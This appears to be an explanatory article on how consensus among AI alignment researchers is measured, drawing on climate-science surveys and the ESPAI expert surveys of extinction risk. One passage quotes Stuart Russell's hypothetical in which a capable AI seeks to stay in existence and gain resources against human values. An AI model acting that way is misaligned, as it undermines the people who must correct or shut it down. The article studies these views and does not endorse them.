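# How consensus among AI alignment researchers is measured through surveys and joint statements

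## How agreement among scientists is measured

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and behave in the ways their developers or users intend. Much of the argument in the field is about systems more capable than people. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, how bad a failure could be and whether today's methods will work on stronger systems. Few outsiders can judge these arguments, so officials and journalists tend to ask the simpler question of what alignment researchers agree on.

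Some policy proposals depend on whether scientists agree. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. As worded in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The institute counts 71,390 signatures. The text contains no threshold for "broad" and names nobody to check whether scientists have reached it, so a government that adopted such a rule would have to settle both.

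### Three meanings of "consensus"

Strictly, a consensus is agreement by nearly all members of a defined group on a stated claim, so anyone who reports one should specify both the group and the claim. People also use the word for a bare majority, though almost half the group may disagree. They use it most loosely for the average of a set of differing estimates, because any set of estimates has an average, however little the people who gave them agree.

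The median answer to a survey does not show how closely the respondents agree. If seven researchers put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is 5%. A newspaper could truthfully report that "experts put the risk at 5%", although only one of the seven gave that answer and another said there was no risk. Majorities do not identify a shared view either, because four of the seven answered 5% or lower and four answered 5% or higher. The mean is about 27%, a figure none of them gave. A second group whose answers all fell between 4% and 6% could have the same median while agreeing closely.

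Climate science is the best example of how people have tried to measure agreement among scientists, because researchers and campaigners have applied four quite different methods to roughly the same claim, that human activity is warming the Earth.

### Counting papers

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes sorted the abstracts of 928 scientific papers published between 1993 and 2003 by their stance on human-caused warming. Three quarters accepted it, explicitly or implicitly, the rest took no position, and none disagreed. The journal *Science* later corrected its description of her search. *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) specifies that she searched for "global climate change", not "climate change". The difference matters because, for the years 1991 to 2011, a search for "climate change" returns 43,548 papers, while "global climate change" and "global warming" together return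 about 12,500.

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues sorted 11,944 abstracts from those 12,500. Of the abstracts that expressed a position, 97.1% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. That percentage is probably the best-known number in the climate debate, but it describes only about 4,000 papers, because two thirds of the abstracts expressed no position.

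The economist Richard Tol at one point counted the abstracts that took no position as non-endorsements, which lowers the share endorsing to about a third. *Consensus on consensus* (2016), a reply by researchers who had run several of the earlier studies, argues that by the same rule there would be no consensus on plate tectonics. That seems right, since geologists do not affirm in every paper that continents move. Cook's team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. Where the abstract took no position, the authors rated just over half of the papers as endorsing human-caused warming. Only 14% of those emailed replied, so this is weak additional evidence against counting such abstracts as non-endorsements.

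*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) examined 3,000 papers drawn at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. Much of the difference from the earlier 97% arises because the newer figure is a share of all papers, including those that take no position. Cook's 2013 study also comes out above 99% if its 78 rejecting abstracts are divided by all 11,944.

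### Surveying scientists

Another way to measure agreement is to ask scientists directly. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman did so in a survey published in 2009. Their main result, as reported in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, was that 97.4% of actively publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming.

Doran and Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a survey, and 3,146 answered. When asked whether human activity is a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. The share was 97%, or 75 of 77, among those who named climate science as their specialty and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Among economic geologists, who study deposits of ore and fuel, 48 of 103 said yes. Seventy-seven answers are enough to show that a large majority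 of these climate specialists agree, but too few to tell 97% from, say, 92%.

The result held up when *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey with a stricter question. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% and generally rose with expertise. Of 153 people whom the team had independently confirmed as climate experts, 98.7% said that the Earth is getting warmer "mostly" because of human activity. A scientist who attributed a third of the warming to people could have said yes to the 2009 question but not to this one.

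A survey result can mislead if the sampling frame, the list from which surveyors draw their invitations, leaves out relevant experts. Doran and Zimmerman used a directory of geoscience faculty, along with researchers at state geological surveys and federal laboratories. A climatologist at an insurance company would probably not have been invited, and no later care in running the survey could have included that person's opinion.

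The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. In 2009 it was 30.7%. LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* reports that 2,780 of 10,929 people responded to the repeat survey, or about 25%.

A low response rate distorts a survey's results only when the people who reply differ in opinion from those who do not, an error called non-response bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about some danger. If 30% of the worried and 30% of the others reply, the survey correctly shows that 20% are worried. But if the subject matters more to the worried, so that 120 of them reply and only 180 of the others do, the response rate is still 30% and the survey shows 40% worried. To detect this error, the surveyors would have to learn something about the people who did not reply, because the replies alone would not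 reveal it.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than what it asks about. In the textbook example, more people say the government should "not allow" a certain kind of speech than say it should "forbid" it, although the two mean the same thing. Changing "significant contributing factor" to "mostly" changes the claim itself, so it is not a wording effect. Surveyors can avoid this confusion by printing the question next to the result.

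Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate call survey response rates "pitiful" and complain that people who test for "the consensus" often fail to define it. The term could mean agreement with every word of an official report, agreement with the basic physics, or support for a particular policy. A respondent who accepts the physics but dislikes the policy could be counted as agreeing or disagreeing, depending on the questionnaire.

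### Collecting signatures

A signed statement is a fixed text that people endorse publicly by adding their names. A cautionary example from climate science is the Oregon Petition, which Arthur Robinson, a biochemist and conservative activist, began circulating in 1998. Its signers urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and declared there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases would cause catastrophic heating. The petition eventually received 31,487 signatures.

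In *No, 30,000 scientists have not said climate change is a hoax*, Greenberg (2017) checked a website's claim that 30,000 scientists had called global warming a hoax invented for money. The petition they signed mentions neither hoaxes nor money. A bachelor's degree in science was enough to sign, and pranksters briefly got Charles Darwin onto the list. According to the petition's own statistics, 12,715 signatories had no higher degree than a bachelor's or its equivalent, and about 9,000 had doctorates. About 12% had trained in fields directly related to the Earth's physical environment.

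The invitation was also a problem. Robinson's mailing included a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, with a covering letter from a former president of the academy. In its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998), the academy disowned both the petition and the manuscript, which no peer-reviewed journal had published. Some signatories may have thought the academy supported the petition, which in fact contradicted the academy's position.

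Even if every signature had come from a well-informed climatologist, the petition would show only that 31,487 people were willing to sign. It could not show what share of scientists agreed, because nobody counted those who read the letter and did not sign. A survey allows at least a rough estimate of that share. Names also stay on a petition after signatories change their minds. When *Scientific American* tried to trace 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, it could identify 26. Of these, eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign (as Greenberg also reports), three did not remember it, one had died and five did not answer.

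### Negotiating an assessment

The fourth instrument is a negotiated report. A committee drafts the report, then revises it using comments from invited participants until the committee can present the text as the participants' shared view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, runs the largest process of this kind. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, an IPCC assessment involves 782 authors and 66,000 papers.

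According to the IPCC (2024), authors write a first draft, and any interested expert may register to comment on it. The authors revise it, and experts and governments then comment on the second draft. The authors must answer every comment on these two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, received 206,478 comments across all stages. Governments then meet to go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists, whose role is to keep every change consistent with the full report. The IPCC says that governments "approve" the summary in this way but only "accept" the full report, which they do not debate line by line.

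The IPCC process produces a sentence rather than a percentage. In 2007 the IPCC called it "very likely" that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2013 "extremely likely". By 2021, according to Monash Lens, it described human influence on warming as "unequivocal". Such wording is hard to dismiss as the work of a faction because governments with strong reasons to object accepted it.

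Requiring consensus makes a text more cautious. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public*, a 2026 paper critical of the IPCC, argues that such a large body avoids public disagreement by leaving out high-end estimates, and that some contributors' private views differ from their official ones. The paper openly pleads for more urgency, so its claim that the IPCC errs on the low side should be treated with some care. The mechanism is plausible either way, because a text that everyone involved can accept will usually be milder than the views of the people at both ends of the range.

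Anonymous surveys, signed statements and negotiated reports provide different kinds of evidence, even when the same people take part. Survey respondents can give their exact opinion anonymously, without consequences if it is unpopular. Signatories must accept or reject a text someone else wrote, knowing that colleagues and employers may see their names on it. Those who decline may object to the claim, the other signatories or a minor detail of the wording. Participants in a negotiation can change the text but have to make concessions in return. The same researcher could honestly put the probability of a danger at 30% in a survey, sign a statement calling it a serious concern and accept a report that says experts disagree.

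### Why alignment is harder to measure than climate

A survey of alignment researchers must first define who belongs to the field. For their 2009 climate survey, Doran and Zimmerman could use a directory of geoscientists. Alignment has no such directory, no standard degree and no professional body whose members everyone would accept as the experts. A surveyor could invite everyone who publishes at the large machine-learning conferences, but most of them work on something else. The surveyor could instead invite the staff of AI safety organisations, but many of them presumably took the job because they were already worried about AI. In the 2009 survey, agreement was 47% in one subgroup and 97% in another, and there it was at least clear which of the two studied the climate. If agreement about alignment rose with specialisation, it would be impossible to tell from the survey alone whether the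 cause was knowledge or the kind of person who specialises.

Counting papers would not show how likely researchers think an AI disaster is. A team that publishes a way to detect deception in AI systems must think deception is possible, but the abstract would read the same whether its members put the chance of a disaster at 1% or 90%.

The claim that AI systems can be aligned is less clearly defined than the claims climate scientists were asked about. Climate scientists could ask each other what was changing the Earth's mean temperature, which had been measured, but alignment has no comparable measurement. The usual definition refers to what "developers or users" intend, and their intentions can conflict, as when a chatbot refuses a user's request because its developer forbade it. The definition also doesn't specify how rarely a system must misbehave to count as aligned, or who judges whether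 it has misbehaved. Two researchers who both answer "yes, we can align such systems" may therefore mean quite different things. One may mean a model that seldom lies to customers, and the other a superintelligence that people could safely leave in charge of a power grid.

The last difficulty is that the alignment questions people most want answered are about systems that haven't been built, trained by methods that haven't been settled. The 97% figure, by contrast, is about warming that thermometers had already recorded, not about how hot the year 2100 will be. Researchers can run experiments on existing models, but even those who agree about every result so far may give opposite answers about later systems, because each is imagining a different system.

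## Surveys of authors at machine-learning conferences

Because there is no directory of alignment researchers, surveyors usually invite researchers who have published at the large machine-learning conferences. The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey led to headlines in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

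### How the 2023 survey worked

The sampling frame for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. The researchers report collecting about 21,800 names and finding e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, which left 18,459 people who could have answered. The frame excluded anyone who had not published at those venues that year, such as an engineer whose employer keeps its research secret or a philosopher who writes about AI risk.

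The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". It did not mention risk because the team did not want people's opinions about AI disasters to influence whether they took part. The e-mails could still have hinted at the subject, since they named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys.

The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering $50 to a random 1,003 people on the list and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was good pay and should have attracted people with no particular interest in the subject. After an advance notice, the invitation and at least four reminders, 2,778 people had answered at least one question by 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

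No respondent saw every question. The survey software gave each person a random set, and most questions reached only 5% to 50% of respondents, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method that she published in October 2025. Nearly all respondents (95%) answered a question about extinction, but some readers saw the smaller totals and concluded that people had skipped those questions. Because the questions were assigned at random, the smaller samples make the results less precise but do not bias them. The team also randomly varied the wording of several questions to see how much it affected the answers.

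### What the respondents said

For the question that made headlines, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 58% gave it at least 5% and 38% at least 10%.

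Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Nearly all respondents also received one of three versions of a question about how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

Asked whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, 70% of respondents said more or much more, 22% said about the same and 8% said less. Three in ten did not ask for more, though TIME's profile *Katja Grace* said that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". The question also covered more than alignment. The team defined safety research as any work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, and gave examples that included making models easier to interpret,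 policy research and, for half of those asked, measuring bias, so a respondent who worried only about unfair hiring software could have answered "much more".

The questions closest to alignment concerned an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces as respondents saw it. Russell considers an AI system that is very good at making decisions that serve its objective. He argues that the objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that a capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. He adds that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example,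 an AI told only to maximise a factory's output might drain the river beside it.

About 1,300 people answered three questions on this argument. Of these, 54% considered the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, while 14% considered it unimportant or not real. A majority (57%) thought the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier. Respondents split almost evenly on the value of working on it now, with 31% rating this as more valuable than working on other problems, 39% as equally valuable and 30% as less valuable.

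These answers do not show whether respondents expect alignment to be solved. Someone could call it much "harder than other problems in AI" and still expect all of them, including alignment, to be solved within twenty years. Respondents could also rate alignment as important and hard yet leave it for later, if they think that the relevant systems are decades away or that today's methods will not work on them.

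When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents had the general public in mind. If so, many researchers attribute the public's worries largely to misunderstanding, even though they give a disaster a 5% chance themselves.

Because the team reused most of its questions, the surveys also show how opinion has moved.

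| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

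### The 85% who did not answer

About 15% of the people invited replied, and 58% of those who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents with that view therefore make up 8.7% of everyone invited. The replies alone are consistent with a total share anywhere from about 9%, if no nonrespondents hold the view, to about 94%, if all of them do.

Neither extreme is believable, but the formula also shows which conclusions a moderate bias would overturn. The claim that most invited researchers give at least 5% is false if *q*, the share of nonrespondents who do so, is below about 49%. Nonrespondents would only have to be somewhat less worried than respondents, 58% of whom give at least 5%. The difference would have to be much larger for serious worry to be rare. For fewer than a tenth of all invited researchers to give at least 10%, only about 5% of nonrespondents could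 do so, compared with 38% of respondents.

A strong but partial bias could also have produced these results. If 28% of the researchers who give at least 5% had replied, and only 9% of the others, the survey would still have had a 15% response rate, with 58% of respondents giving at least 5%. The true share would then be about 32%.

Grace's team has several kinds of evidence on how likely a bias of that size is. One is how many people started the survey but gave up. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. In Grace's worst case, where the least worried 5% left early and another 5% skipped the extinction question, the median is still 5%. A smaller share finished earlier editions, with 73% of respondents reaching the end in 2022. For the 2016 survey, Grace (2017) writes in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*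 that three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about outcomes. Nearly four times as many people had not answered at all, and she says of their views, "we don't know".

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, which is a severe assumption, including them would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%.

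The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These gaps affect the results only where the groups' answers differ, and most differences were small. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the result. Researchers with twenty years or more in their field were slightly less worried, with 48% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

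This kind of comparison can detect bias only in traits that public records show. Two professors of the same age, country and citation count may disagree about whether talk of extinction is silly, and that may determine which of them responds to the survey. Some people do decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined give a reason, and of the twelve who did, two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

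People interested in AI safety may well reply to these surveys more often, and the most useful check would compare their answers with those of people who don't care about the subject. Grace came close to this by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said "a great deal", the answer to expect from people who work on AI safety. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", a group that includes people who could not remember ever thinking about it, the median on the extinction questions was also 5%, so respondents with a strong interest in AI safety did not produce the headline number.

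That finding is evidence against one kind of bias, but it also makes the 5% less valuable as expert judgement. Someone who has discussed a subject twice in passing is reporting an impression when they give it a probability in a sixteen-minute survey. Respondents who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a higher median, 9%. They may know more, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

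### The critics and Grace's replies

Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Her objection is sound because all six venues surveyed were technical, so the results apply only to that side of the field. The 2022 survey had covered two venues, and authors from the four added in 2023 gave much the same answers as the rest, but this is little evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered.

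Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she generally does with e-mailed requests for work from strangers. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". The citation figures show she was right about the junior people, though highly cited authors who did reply were about as worried as everyone else. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. A rate of 15% is therefore respectable for a survey of this size, but the low response still matters, because the arithmetic above does not depend on how other surveys did.

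Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many of them reflect the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question about five outcomes does require this assumption, but the extinction questions do not, and their medians were just as high. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions mentioned extinction without describing how it would happen.

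Grace concedes part of van Erven's point. She writes that it is unclear what respondents have in mind when they give a probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, and that literal extinction may be a small part of it. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers commonly talk more about those. Calling the 5% a "risk of extinction" in a headline therefore goes beyond what respondents answered.

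Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias only to introduce bias for the funders. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can redo the analysis. Funders' interests could more easily affect which questions a group thinks worth asking, and Grace and the critics do not really disagree about that. She told *Scientific American* that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

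Dietterich's most serious doubt was whether the guesses are worth anything, since he thinks few respondents analyse the risk carefully. Grace admits that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She defends asking for them because the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. This defence holds even if every forecast in the survey is bad, because it concerns what researchers believe. It does not justify inferring from "researchers say 5%" that the risk is about 5%.

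Finally, Grace writes that surveys rarely eliminate non-response, but concedes that her team could have done more to measure it, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra replies differed. We would learn more about the 85% who did not respond from that experiment than from comparing citation counts.

### Three other surveys

In late 2019 a group that included two members of the 2016 ESPAI team surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 524 of 2,652 people replied, or 20%. The median respondent gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in ESPAI. The 2019 survey asked about a less demanding technology, machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them,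 which may explain some of the gap. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 2%. On a score that combined all five outcomes, the 2019 answers did not differ significantly from those of 2016.

The same survey allows a partial check on how well researchers predict their own field. In 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033. In 2019 respondents moved that date to 2024, only months before a system reached the milestone in March 2020. The 2016 forecasts were more accurate across the whole list of milestones. They implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were, which is within the margin of error. More recent progress has surprised experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that experts expected AI to need years to write a good high-school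 history essay, a task on ESPAI's list, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed it within months. These results don't show whether the same people overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, ran their own survey in 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 of a target population of 6,323 people responded, or about 5%. Of these respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result is compatible with ESPAI's higher figure of 58%, because a person who puts the chance at 5% might or might not call it "plausible".

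*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer, a practice other surveys should copy. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are useful and that larger models can solve practical problems. They underestimated support for ideas from linguistics. Researchers can therefore be badly wrong about what their own field thinks, so even an eminent scientist's remark that "most of my colleagues agree" is poor evidence of agreement.

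The largest of the three surveys came from University College London in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and the result has become the standard reply to ESPAI. Writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey "suggests not". Intelligibberish covered the survey under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but according to the article, 3% is the share who named existential risk when they had to name the one thing that most worried them about AI.

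Asking researchers to name their top worry does not measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put extinction at 5%, think misinformation nearly certain, and name misinformation. ESPAI's respondents would probably have done much the same, since 86% of them said that AI-generated falsehoods such as deepfakes deserve substantial or extreme concern. The 3% figure shows that extinction is seldom researchers' top worry, but it does not show that only 3% worry about it.

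The London survey also has a larger non-response problem than ESPAI. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, so the share of all invited researchers who would name existential risk could logically lie anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. She adds that the team did not make clear how it chose the survey population, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace runs ESPAI, so she is not neutral, but anyone who distrusts ESPAI for its 15% response rate has more reason to distrust the London survey.

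### How old the answers are

The 2023 answers are more than three years old and predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the London survey has the same weakness. Opinions on timing can change quickly. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years closer. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome has been much steadier, but it may no longer hold.

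AI Impacts has since released the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in 2023. Grace says the 2024 invitations went to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%, about half the 2023 rate, and the unknown opinions of those who didn't respond matter even more.

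*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Opinion may have shifted that far in three years. But the gap could also come from a different mix of respondents or from the wording, since one question offered "stopping" as an answer and the other was about the ideal speed of progress.

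## How question wording changes the answers

When two surveys differ in both their questions and their respondents, we can't tell how much of the gap in their results comes from the wording. Grace's team avoided this problem for several ESPAI questions by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups within the same survey. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the questions.

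### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, about half of the respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter answered the same question with a 100-year limit. The remaining quarter answered a version that named a different cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Nearly everyone also answered the question about five long-run outcomes. It appears in the last row of this table of results from Grace and colleagues.

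| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

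In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability that AI advances would end humanity was 5%, but the median for this happening through loss of control of AI was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could end humanity. A terrorist might also use a perfectly obedient system to design a virus. Anyone who gives 10% to the narrower event should therefore give at least 10% to the wider one. The same rule holds for medians. At least half of any group gives the wider event a probability no higher than the group's median for it. If those people are coherent, they give the narrower event no higher a probability either, so its median can't exceed the wider event's.

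No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The comparison is evidence that some respondents' probabilities, taken literally, were incoherent, but it doesn't show whose or how many, or which figure is closer to what researchers believe. Many would probably have noticed the conflict and adjusted their answers if they had seen the two questions together. Some may also have misread the second question as "if we cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", which could coherently have a higher answer.

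Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed this pattern in 1982, when they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and "inability to control" may have had that effect here.

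The two medians make the effect look larger than it was. Because respondents favor round numbers, a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% for the wider event and 51% for the narrower one, just under and just over half. If about ten of the 661 people who saw the control question had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would have fallen below 10%. The means, 16% and 19%, are a better guide to the size of the effect. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the doubling in the medians.

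Fewer people gave a probability of at least 10% when the question asked about extinction within 100 years rather than at any time. That is consistent because extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

The last row of the table is harder to explain because largely the same people answered both kinds of question. They gave an average of 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome but between 14% and 19% to extinction or disempowerment, which most people would call extremely bad. The two are not strictly comparable, since a respondent might expect a disaster from AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence. The layout of the questions is probably part of the reason. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, one of which was "extremely bad", but wrote a single number for extinction or disempowerment.

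This also makes the drop in the mean for an extremely bad outcome after 2022 harder to interpret. The mean for extinction from AI advances was 16% in both years, and the mean for the control question fell only from 21% to 19%. The 2022 figures for these two questions come from about 150 people each, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed. Still, someone could report that researchers were calming down, or the opposite, by choosing which question to cite.

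### Tasks, jobs and dates

Wording had much larger effects on the forecasts of when AI will outperform people. The 2047 date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence comes from a question about every *task*. A different group answered the same kind of question about every *occupation*, and their 50% date was 2116. The 10% dates were closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, so companies' slowness to change can't explain the gap between the answers. That gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

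Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the 69-year gap between answers to the question about tasks and the question about occupations, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and respondents also had to name a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. If so, the order of the questions explains part of the gap, and asking about all occupations first would shrink it.

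The team also made a rougher estimate without asking for a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years forecast for tasks and far from the 93 years forecast for occupations, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

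Another experiment changed only how people gave their forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For the forecast about tasks, the average curve reached 50% at 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

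Both formats describe the same curve, so a person with a settled opinion would give the same forecast in either. The answers may have differed because respondents took hints from the numbers in the questions. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that it will get there, whereas a list of dates lets a sceptic give low probabilities throughout. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats' results, about 2040 and 2057, so it depends partly on the decision to use both.

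The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which Grace's team emphasised in its results. ESPAI is still more reliable for tracking changes in when researchers expect advanced AI than for establishing the date itself. The team used both formats in both years, so any distortion they cause should mostly cancel out in a comparison between years. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

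Some changes of wording have little effect on the answers. For the question on whether society should give AI safety research more priority, all respondents saw four examples of such research, and half saw a fifth, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, even though the fifth example might have attracted support from people who care about discrimination but not about extinction. With 1,329 respondents, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one above about 0.15 standard deviations. Perhaps people who cared about bias already counted it as a risk of AI.

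### Odds instead of percentages

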